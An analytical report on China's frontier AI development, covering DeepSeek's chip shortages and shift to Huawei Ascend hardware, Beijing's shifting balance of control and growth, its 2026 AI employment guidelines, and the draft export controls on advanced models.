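That drawback has probably grown since the 2022 stocks ran down. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint and said China's main gap with the United States was in resources rather than know-how. Qian says the shortage of computing power leaves researchers in Chinese labs less free to test new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit Chinese scientists who work in America. Those scientists would also earn roughly an eighth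 as much in China.

### What delayed DeepSeek's R2?

Training a large model requires more of the hardware than running one. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the rest. Answering a user's question, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips. Chinese processors became good enough for inference well before they could train a frontier model.

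The push to use domestic chips seems to have delayed DeepSeek's work in 2025. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged the company to move to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January. The newspaper's sources, as summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, said Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for R2, the planned successor. They said DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference, and missed the planned May launch.

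The Information had given a different explanation in June. According to TechNode (2025), it reported that the main obstacle was the shortage of H20s and that Liang was also unhappy with R2's performance. DeepSeek had used 50,000 Nvidia chips for R1, 30,000 of them H20s, so losing that supply would have mattered a great deal.

Both accounts could be true. A lab that lost months on Ascend and then returned to Nvidia would have needed H20s just when they were scarce, and a rushed model might well have disappointed its founder. The accounts still differ on who was to blame, since American controls caused the shortage while Chinese officials, if the Financial Times is right, caused the failed attempt to use Ascend.

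The delay that officials caused can't have lasted more than about seven months. They made their request after R1 came out in January 2025, and DeepSeek had switched back by the time the Financial Times reported the story in mid-August. The delay was probably shorter, because researchers could keep working on data and methods while engineers struggled with the chips. Still, a few months is a large part of the six to nine months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

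Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) also describes the officials as encouraging DeepSeek rather than ordering it. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia, so officials either accepted that a working model mattered more or did not insist. Other labs may have turned down similar requests, but outsiders would have no way of knowing. The R2 story is good evidence that self-reliance can slow a lab down, but it is one case that rests on unnamed sources.

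### Huawei's chips since then

Huawei's role in DeepSeek's work has grown since 2025, though much of the evidence comes from companies and officials who want Chinese chips to look good.

| Date | Claim | Who made it | How far it is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | V3.1 stores its numbers in a format suited to coming Chinese chips | DeepSeek | Confirmed by the company |
| April 2026 | Ascend chips did some of V4's training | Huawei | Company claim; share of the work unknown |
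| June 2026 | About 1,000 Ascend chips post-trained V4 | A Huawei-led team and the Shenzhen government | Claim by interested parties |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek's software tools support Ascend | DeepSeek | Confirmed; the code is public |
| November 2026 | V5 will train on Ascend chips | Unnamed industry sources | Unconfirmed plan |

DeepSeek's V4 was the first strong sign of progress. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, DeepSeek launched a preview on 24 April 2026 and had adapted the model to Huawei's chips. It let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test the model in advance. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had said earlier that month that a DeepSeek launch on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. But running V4 on Huawei's chips is mostly inference, which the chips could already do. Huawei's statement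 that its chips did some of the training doesn't specify whether that meant most of a long run or a small experiment.

A more specific claim came in June, when the government of Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's full 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training starts from a model that already works, so the team did not have to repeat V4's pre-training. Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

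The next test is V5, which DeepSeek plans to train on Huawei chips, according to a report in the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily cited by TechNode in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the newer Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. DeepSeek has had more time to prepare than it had with R2. At the end of September it published Ascend versions of several of its own programming tools, which its engineers would need to train efficiently.

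Shan and Patel (2026) tested the Ascend 950PR for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, consider Huawei's software mature. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027, partly because of pressure to build a fully Chinese system. They also think the arrangement suits both companies because DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere and Huawei has no frontier lab of its own to prove that its chips work.

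If V5 succeeds on Ascend, self-reliance could begin to speed up Chinese labs by giving them chips that Washington can't cut off. The gain would depend on how many chips Huawei can make. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. That is less than a third as many chips as the Nvidia ones DeepSeek reportedly used for R1, though the 950 is a newer design, so the numbers alone aren't a fair comparison.

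Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry, and that other companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek was spending money on China's long-term independence that could have gone towards its next model. Its investors seem to have worried about this, since they asked more questions about training on domestic chips than about anything else.

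### Would the labs hurry anyway?

Liang's remarks come from a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript spread across Chinese social media in July, and DeepSeek did not confirm its authenticity, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. Bloomberg could not verify it. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a second fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by the coverage. Two months before the leak, TMTPOST had also reported the main message, that research would come before profit. The transcript is probably authentic in substance, though Liang had reason to sound ambitious because he was trying to impress investors.

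The Chinese news site ifeng summarised the meeting in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), or roughly "contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting revealed". In the summary, Liang says DeepSeek's one main goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he describes a series of steps towards it. Last year's step was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and this year's is agents. Next come models that keep learning as they work, then AI that improves itself and helps people build more advanced AI, and finally robots.

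Liang also speaks repeatedly of "restraint", by which he means that DeepSeek gives up video generation, fast user growth and maximum profit to raise its chances of reaching AGI. The word could mislead readers into thinking the lab is cautious. ChinaTalk notes that the possible dangers of AGI never came up in four hours.

The party-state did not create this ambition. Before DeepSeek existed, Liang's hedge fund High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster with 1,100 processors, then 1 billion yuan on one with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, he said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). High-Flyer must have bought most of the A100s before American controls cut off the chip in 2022. Yu's 2024 interview *Deepseek* describes the fund as the only company outside China's technology giants with as many A100s. In that interview, Liang complained that Chinese firms settled for copying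 and commercial products instead of "hardcore innovation", and he seems to have wanted to push them to do more.

Liang reportedly told investors at the May meeting that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek failed. ChinaTalk reads this as a promise to manage money carefully, and a literal reading would be odd when a state fund was about to become a shareholder. Liang seems to have accepted some of the role of national champion. He spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing the end of China's dependence on foreign hardware. A founder can have his own reasons to pursue AGI and also share Beijing's wish for independence, so it is hard to tell how much of what he does is a response to pressure.

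Other labs have published less about their motives. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot has two goals, AGI and globalisation. Globalisation alone would push it towards the frontier, because abroad it has to compete with American models without the protection it has at home. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who came from OpenAI, has said that he wants to build a long-term AGI organisation in China (translated by CNBC, quoted in the blog Awesome Capital, 2026). According to the same report, Baidu's Robin Li once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034. Chinese executives disagree about how soon it will come.

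Competition between the labs may matter more than any of these beliefs. DeepSeek refused outside investment for years but changed its mind in 2026 under pressure from ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Standard. The release of DeepSeek's V4 in April cut the share prices of Z.ai and MiniMax by 9 percent each, so both companies had reason to worry about a rival's model without any prompting from officials. In ifeng's summary, Liang ranks cost first and time second in deciding who wins, and says a few months' difference can change the result completely.

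DeepSeek doesn't seem to work at a frantic pace. Its researchers rarely work overtime and may spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing, as long as there are spare chips. To ChinaTalk, Liang doesn't sound like he is in a hurry. He believes larger models will be better, and he told investors that only a lack of computing power keeps DeepSeek from training them. He says he aims to narrow the gap with America to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the computing power. More chips would help such a company far more than further encouragement from Beijing.

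State pressure could still matter for firms that are less committed to AI. Tencent makes most of its money from games and advertising, and it might have spent less on AI if China's leadership had shown no interest. This would be difficult to prove, because Tencent also faced competition from ByteDance's chatbot.

### Sheehan, Chorzempa and Qian

In interviews and reading, Thompson found disagreement about what China wants from AI. Matt Sheehan thinks Xi Jinping values AI mainly for what it can do for other industries. He also says Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem into a story about how close AGI is, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. The official targets support his view, since they count adoption and sales.

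Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, more seriously than most people believe. He cites DeepSeek's and Moonshot's stated goals, and earnings calls on which other labs talk about self-improvement. Earnings calls are weak evidence because executives have a reason to say what shareholders like to hear. DeepSeek's history is stronger evidence, since Liang has put billions of yuan of his own money into research and turned away easier business.

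Sheehan and Chorzempa can both be right, because Sheehan mostly describes the leadership and Chorzempa the labs. Xi could want AI in every factory while Liang uses the prestige and investment this brings to pursue AGI. The two views would conflict only if the leadership forced labs to work on factory software instead of AGI, and there is little sign of that at DeepSeek, where Liang turns down most side projects.

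Qian disagrees with Chorzempa more directly. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay that Thompson quotes, she argues that Chinese scientists mostly expect human-level intelligence to need experience of the physical world. They imagine it arriving gradually through robots, while Silicon Valley imagines software rapidly improving itself. She thinks each vision reflects the resources available, because the United States has plenty of chips, while China has few chips but a strong robotics industry.

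Liang doesn't fit this description well. He thinks robots will come after AI learns to improve itself, and that world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings behave, have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. Thompson also mentions a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which would govern its own improvement without human help. Qian could reply that one unusual founder tells us little about Chinese scientists in general. Liang also shares part of their vision, since he says people ultimately need labour rather than another computer interface.

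The order of the steps matters for speed. If Qian's scientists are right, progress will depend on how quickly robots can gather experience, so AI+ money for factories and machines would help advance the frontier. If Liang is right, progress will depend on how many experiments a lab can run. He would then need far more than 16,000 chips from Huawei, and filling a province's factories with robots would do little to help him.

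## Does concern for regime stability lead to control or to growth?

China's leaders want to control AI companies and also want them to grow, for much the same reason. They worry about anything that could weaken the party's hold on power, and AI could do that by spreading too freely or by advancing too slowly.

*China is scared of AI*, a New York Times essay by Chan (2026), describes the fears that lead to control. Policymakers worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan, and users who become psychologically dependent on a program. Their worst fear is a mass movement strong enough to topple the party. Job losses add to this danger because people who lose their work at the same time and for the same reason may protest together.

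But a weak economy also threatens the party, and strict control can too. In late 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against the Covid lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Singer and Sheehan trace the protesters' anger to both the failing economy and the harshness of the restrictions. Growth gives people jobs and higher wages, and technical strength makes China less vulnerable to threats from Washington.

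AI brings the two aims into direct conflict. Singer argues that spreading AI quickly through the economy could help with the property crisis, an ageing population and weak consumer confidence. But the same rapid spread could disrupt people's lives faster than the state can manage.

### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

While the CAC was softening its generative-AI rules, Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese AI scholar, published an analysis with this phrase in its title. Singer and Sheehan say the phrase is common in party circles.

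In Chinese official language, security includes the party's hold on power as well as borders and computer networks. A country that stops developing has fewer jobs and depends more on foreign technology, and both endanger the party. So a rule meant to protect security can reduce it if the rule slows growth enough. An official who wanted looser chatbot rules could make this argument without seeming careless about security.

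A related formula is that officials should "attach equal importance to development and security". In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan tentatively dates it to around 2014, when Xi Jinping used it to make officials who put growth first pay more attention to security. In his account, it appeared again in the 2023 generative-AI rules, after the crackdown on technology companies, and this time it encouraged officials to give more weight to growth. Its effect depends on what officials were doing before, so the words alone don't show whether Beijing is about to tighten or loosen its rules.

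Neither phrase requires a more capable model, because "development" means economic development in general.

### Singer and Sheehan's four periods

Singer and Sheehan think Beijing's choices follow a cycle. When the leaders believe China is technologically strong and the economy is healthy, they tighten control, because they think the country can withstand it. When they feel weak, they loosen control and look to technology for growth.

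| Period | How Chinese AI looked to the leaders | Economy | Lead agency | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with 48 percent of world equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Ministry of Science and Technology | Investment and few rules |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some areas, such as facial recognition | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | CAC | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, punishment of large platforms |
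| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, and at risk of losing access to chips | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 and 5.4 percent in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | CAC and NDRC | Softer generative-AI rules, delay of the AI law |
| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | At the frontier after DeepSeek's R1 | Venture funding for AI start-ups down almost 50 percent in a year | Undecided | Signs of tighter control alongside the AI+ campaign |

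The last period did not fit the earlier pattern. DeepSeek's success gave the leaders confidence in Chinese AI, which pointed towards control, but consumers, local governments and investors were still short of money, which pointed towards growth. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening but said Beijing had become harder to predict.

They call this the first time since 2017 that the two conditions had moved in opposite directions, but their Go-Go Era also looks mixed. The economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year while the leaders believed that China was behind in AI, and they chose growth. If technological confidence mattered more than the economy then, it may matter more now, which would mean tighter control despite the weak economy.

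The dates are also less neat than the table suggests. Officials stopped Ant's share sale in November 2020, in a year when the economy grew by only 2.3 percent. The CAC published its strict draft on generative AI in April 2023, when leaders were already alarmed about ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan explain that regulators were still following their old habits. That is plausible, but a theory that allows for such delays is hard to disprove with only three turning points.

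It's also hard to know how confident the leaders feel. Analysts often have to infer this from policy, so they can't use it to explain the same policy. Singer and Sheehan offer some separate evidence, such as the success of Chinese facial-recognition companies before the crackdown.

### What Beijing has done since 2025

Officials have tightened some rules since DeepSeek's breakthrough and promoted AI at the same time.

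| Date | What officials did | Direction | Part of the cycle that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Screened DeepSeek's investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone | Control | Confidence in AI |
| March 2025 | Adopted detailed labelling rules for AI-generated content | Control | Confidence in AI |
| August 2025 | Published the AI+ plan | Promotion | Weak economy |
| October 2025 | Told government offices how to use large models | Promotion | Weak economy |
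| January 2026 | Published a plan for AI in manufacturing | Promotion | Weak economy |
| April and May 2026 | Undid the Manus sale and reportedly limited travel by leading AI staff | Control | Confidence in AI |
| July 2026 | Began enforcing rules on human-like chatbots | Control | Confidence in AI |
| October 2026 | Asked companies to limit AI's harm to jobs, and state funds to support AI companies | Both | Neither alone |

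This is a weak test because almost every move fits one part of the cycle. When one condition favors control and the other favors growth, either choice seems to confirm the theory.

Singer and Sheehan claimed more specifically that Beijing might impose more controls if the economy improved. The economy did not clearly improve. The government set a growth target of 4.5 to 5 percent for 2026, after three years in which growth averaged more than 5 percent, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In September 2026 the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18 percent, slightly higher than a year earlier, according to *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Beijing tightened controls anyway, so confidence in AI seems to have predicted the tightening better than the economy did.

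The weak economy did not lead to the kind of loosening seen in 2023. Since 2023, officials have mostly added support for AI and left the existing restrictions in place. Generative-AI filings have sped up, which may be the closest thing to loosening, but companies still have to pass the same kinds of tests.

Singer and Sheehan therefore seem to have been right to expect more control, but their cycle doesn't explain why so much promotion came with it. It also does little to predict which controls Beijing would choose. Most of the controls in the table do the economy little harm, since labeling a video or banning the sale of one company abroad doesn't stop factories from using AI.

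### Ministries, foreign shocks and public anger

Officials may also disagree with one another. In China's bureaucracy, the order in which ministries sign a major regulation reflects their influence and affects budgets and careers. The NDRC signed the 2023 Interim Measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. It also gained a role in checking how new regulations affect the economy, including business confidence. On this view, Beijing loosened its rules because a ministry responsible for growth gained power over one responsible for content.

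But China's leaders gave the NDRC that power after ChatGPT, so the contest between ministries partly reflects the leaders' change of mind. The division between the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has since become less clear. The CAC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which it wrote with the NDRC, help government offices use AI. Both agencies also joined the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies in MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

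Sheehan has heard that the two agencies may be swapping roles. The CAC, once feared for its punishments, now reportedly offers to help companies comply with its rules. The NDRC is said to be increasingly worried about AI's effect on jobs. One rumour is that He Lifeng, a vice-premier who ran the NDRC until 2023, commissioned a study of the subject. Sheehan warns readers not to put much weight on these accounts.

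Foreign events explain the timing of some decisions better than the leaders' general mood does. Officials softened their rules after ChatGPT came out, and they reversed Meta's purchase of Manus. Beijing wants to catch up when American firms advance and to hold on to what it has when they try to buy it. It might have reversed the Manus sale whether it felt strong or weak.

Public anger is another common cause of new rules. Sheehan writes that a viral magazine story shaped China's first AI regulation, and that arguments about face-swapping apps first drew the party's attention to deepfakes. Censors learn what angers the public by reading posts to decide which to remove. The timing of rules that start this way depends more on the news than on any cycle.

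Some caution may come from doubts about the technology. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes a growing group of Chinese critics in media, policy and science who think AI may not bring the growth many expect, and that officials are deploying it without enough coordination. An official who agreed might cancel a project because it wasted money.

Beijing may instead tighten control and promote growth at the same time. Chinese policy writers sometimes describe the benefits of AI as "addition" and the removal of its dangers as "subtraction", and treat both as part of the same job. This explanation fits the years since 2025 better than a swing between control and growth, but unlike Singer and Sheehan's cycle, it doesn't explain why the rules changed so much between 2021 and 2023.

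### Why officials began to worry about jobs

Jobs are a useful test because AI could strengthen the economy and cause unrest at the same time. Early in 2024, Sheehan asked about 12 people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks for the coming decade, and they put AI's effect on jobs sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, it came second, almost level with misinformation. He calls the surveys "very unscientific", but they match a change he saw elsewhere.

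He thinks the earlier calm came from experience. China's economic output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, even though state companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001. Leaders who lived through this could reasonably expect new jobs to replace the old ones again.

In 2024, however, the technology company Baidu began a large rollout of robotaxis in Wuhan. In June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Someone also told Sheehan that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering robotaxis and then cancelling, but he could find no record of it. Several influential policy advisers told him separately that the events in Wuhan had changed official thinking. The incident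 was small, but it came when many young people couldn't find work and many employees were having their pay cut.

Official language about AI's effect on jobs became more explicit over the next two years. The 2024 version of the government's AI safety framework referred vaguely to AI changing "traditional views on employment", while the 2025 version warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. The August 2025 AI+ plan, which aimed to spread AI as widely as possible, also called for assessments of the risk to jobs. A national standard then gave companies guidance on these assessments but did not make them compulsory.

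In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a separate policy on AI's impact on jobs (People's Daily Online, *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs*, 2026). In June the State Council published its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, which links jobs to the country's long-term stability and treats preventing mass unemployment as a minimum requirement. The promised policy appeared on 23 October.

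### The October 2026 guidelines

In its 18-measure guidelines, the State Council says officials should be careful about how widely and how fast companies use AI in labour-intensive industries, and should favour its use in dangerous jobs or where workers are scarce. It encourages companies that adopt AI on a large scale to create an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers early and help them find other work. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, adds that some projects will need an assessment of their effect on jobs, in markets that companies already need official permission to enter. Officials must also include AI in their plans for dealing with mass unemployment.

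The same guidelines support the industry that might cause the losses. They direct state funds, including the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, to back AI companies, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. That fund took part in DeepSeek's first fundraising. The State Council expects AI companies to create new occupations and wants the rest of the economy to have time to adjust.

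Officials have few other ways to protect workers. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai Fang, one of China's leading labour economists, recommends better welfare and changes to the household registration system, which ties many public services to a person's registered home. But Xi has warned against "welfarism", which he believes makes people idle. If the leadership wants to avoid both mass unemployment and generous benefits, it has more reason to slow layoffs.

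### Has concern about jobs slowed any deployment?

There is little evidence that it has. Sheehan describes how the Wuhan protests changed officials' thinking, but he doesn't mention any order to take the robotaxis off the road. Infobae's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says the October guidelines set no general duties or deadlines for companies. SocialMag's *IA et emploi* (2026) adds that they contain no general ban on layoffs.

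AI use has kept growing despite officials' worries. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI, according to official figures reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI in the first half of 2026. Both figures predate the October guidelines, so they can't show whether the guidelines work. Adoption might have grown faster if officials had been less worried, but the figures show no sign of a sudden stop.

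Employment law may cause more delay. In a case that Beijing's labour bureau publicised, an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss someone just because AI could now do the job. According to state media, the arbitrator reasoned that adopting AI is the company's own decision, so the company should bear the risk. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes several such cases and reports that employers' lawyers now expect companies to consider retraining, other posts or extra pay, which makes it more expensive to replace staff.

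However, it doesn't stop a company from using AI and hiring fewer people. Protecting existing workers could therefore make it harder for graduates to find jobs, and officials already worry about youth unemployment. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want some friction to buy time and see it as temporary. He also doubts that a company with hundreds of foreign competitors could keep paying workers it no longer needs, though China's dominance in manufacturing may give its firms more room to do so.

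The assessments for projects that need a permit, which might include a robotaxi service, could have a stronger effect because an official could refuse or delay permission. The state can stop a use of AI quickly when it wants to. Singer describes how technology companies had to switch off AI functions across China during the four-day university entrance exam in 2025 to prevent cheating. That order lasted only a short time and had a clear purpose, while a limit on automation would cost companies money for years.

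The guidelines are even less likely to slow frontier development. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, told China Daily that the guidelines bring employment goals into AI development from the research stage onwards, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. But the main measures concern companies that replace workers with AI, and a lab doesn't replace anyone just by training a stronger model. If businesses adopted AI more slowly, labs would earn less from them, but DeepSeek gets far more of its money from investors.

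### What if Chinese labs draw level?

If Singer and Sheehan are right, Beijing would probably tighten control as Chinese labs approached American ones. Many Americans fear instead that China's leaders would push AI development hardest when they were close to taking the lead. The cycle gives some reason to doubt this, because leaders who think they are winning may believe they can tighten the rules without falling behind.

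But the 2020–22 crackdown restricted content and punished large companies without limiting how capable AI systems could become. If Chinese labs caught up now, we should expect stricter rules on content and more limits on who may buy AI companies or hire their researchers. A limit on training would be new, and Beijing would be reluctant to accept the economic cost with youth unemployment at nearly 20 percent.

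Any such restraint might also be temporary. After ChatGPT's release, China's leaders became convinced that the country had fallen behind, and within eight months the CAC had softened its rules. Another major American advance could have the same effect. A slowdown that began because Beijing felt secure would then end just as competition became most intense.

What China's leaders believe about the gap may matter more than its measured size. The gap appeared to widen in November 2026, but that month an NDRC official told reporters that China had become a world leader in the speed of AI development and the breadth of its use. If the leadership shares that view, it may keep adding controls even while Chinese labs are behind.

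## What do the export limits proposed in 2026 restrain?

In July 2026 news outlets reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. Foreigners can use a model on a Chinese company's servers, or they can receive its weights and code and run it without the company. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft rule that deals mainly with handing over weights and code. Under the draft, foreigners could still use even the strongest Chinese models through websites and apps.

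### Bans, licences and registration

The draft would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. MOFCOM has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001, and ChinaTalk notes that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), there is also a precedent in AI from 2020, when Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos.

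Of the 40 new entries, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note by the American law firm Akin, lists many of them.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
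| Ban | Models trained on China's "core data" |
| Ban | High-performance agents for use in defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems |
| Licence | Core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Licence | Models trained on "important data" |
| Licence | AI that helps find software flaws |
| Licence | Designs for advanced AI chips |

Chinese law ranks data by how much harm a leak could do. A leak of important data could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, and core data is more sensitive still. Under the draft, a company could not export a model trained on core data, even if none of that data left the country with it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exemption for models trained on important data if, among other conditions, that data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used and the model does not reproduce it.

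Licences come in two forms. For an ordinary licence, officials review the application and may refuse it. An automatic licence is still a legal requirement, but MOFCOM promises to let the export go ahead almost as soon as the company files. Akin says the ministry has not released all the details of the automatic procedure.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October a company has had to register with MOFCOM before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of the Chinese company that holds it, as happened when Meta bought Manus. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong financial news service, exporters must name the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use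 and the expected value.

Registering a transfer tells officials about it in advance but isn't a request for permission. Officials can then use informal powers they already have, such as summoning the managers. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license. It's unclear whether a lab has to register when it posts weights for anyone to download. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may cover such releases, but Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

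Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and officials don't seem to have adopted it by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note by the Korean law firm Yulchon dated 1 December, says the final scope is still to be determined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes the controls as a proposal. Neither note mentions a final rule, though both firms may have written them before those dates.

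### What a lab could still send abroad

MOFCOM answered reporters' questions when it published the draft, and the technology site IT之家 reprinted the answers in full. Suppose Moonshot builds a successor to Kimi K3 that needs a licence under the draft. The answers suggest the following treatment:

| What Moonshot wants to do | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | No licence |
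| Put a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Install the full model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence, with no promise that it will be automatic |
| Train a larger model in Beijing | No licence |

Publishing a model's weights openly would therefore be easier than delivering them to one foreign bank. MOFCOM says it wants to support open-source AI, and the rule would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. But a bank in Singapore that wanted a private copy of an unpublished model would have to wait for approval from officials in Beijing.

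The limits' effect on foreign cloud companies is less clear. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times. If one of those models needed a licence and Z.ai had not published its weights, installing it on Amazon's servers would probably count as an export, because the servers don't belong to Z.ai.

### Three tests, and how Kimi K3 fares

The draft would require a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training and running it efficiently. A lab might therefore need a licence to share its training code with a foreign partner even if it kept the weights at home.

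| Test | Threshold | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 10^26 operations | Not met, since the largest Chinese runs are around 2×10^25 |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Met, at 2.8 trillion |
| Ranking | Top ten in the world on a public measure | Probably met |

The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of the threshold computation, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by ChinaTalk, so a Chinese lab would need a run five times as large as any so far to meet the computation test. K3 would still need a licence because of its size, reported in TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, and perhaps because it ranked first in website coding on a public leaderboard.

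K3 can be so large and yet fall so far short on computation because Chinese labs often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. Training cost depends mainly on the part that is working. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a word or part of a word. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B appears to give both sizes, 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 50 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the computation would be:

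6 × 95 billion × 50 trillion ≈ 2.9×10^25 operations

A model of the same size with every parameter active would need about 7.2×10^26 operations, seven times the threshold. The size test therefore matters much more than the computation test for Chinese labs. ChinaTalk lists only four Chinese models since mid-2024 that exceed 2 trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek's V4, at 1.6 trillion, is below the size threshold. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan to exceed it, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

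A lab could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test would be harder to avoid. It applies to any model in the world's top ten for overall performance, specialised skills, number of user requests, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count, and rankings often differ. A cheap, modest model could need a licence because many people use it, and another could need one because it is unusually safe.

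Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate ground for control, and ChinaTalk also says that meeting any one of the three tests is enough. The Straits Times instead describes the tests as applying to models trained on important data, which would mean that K3 needs a licence only if Moonshot used such data. The first reading is more likely to be correct, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk both worked through the draft's entries in detail.

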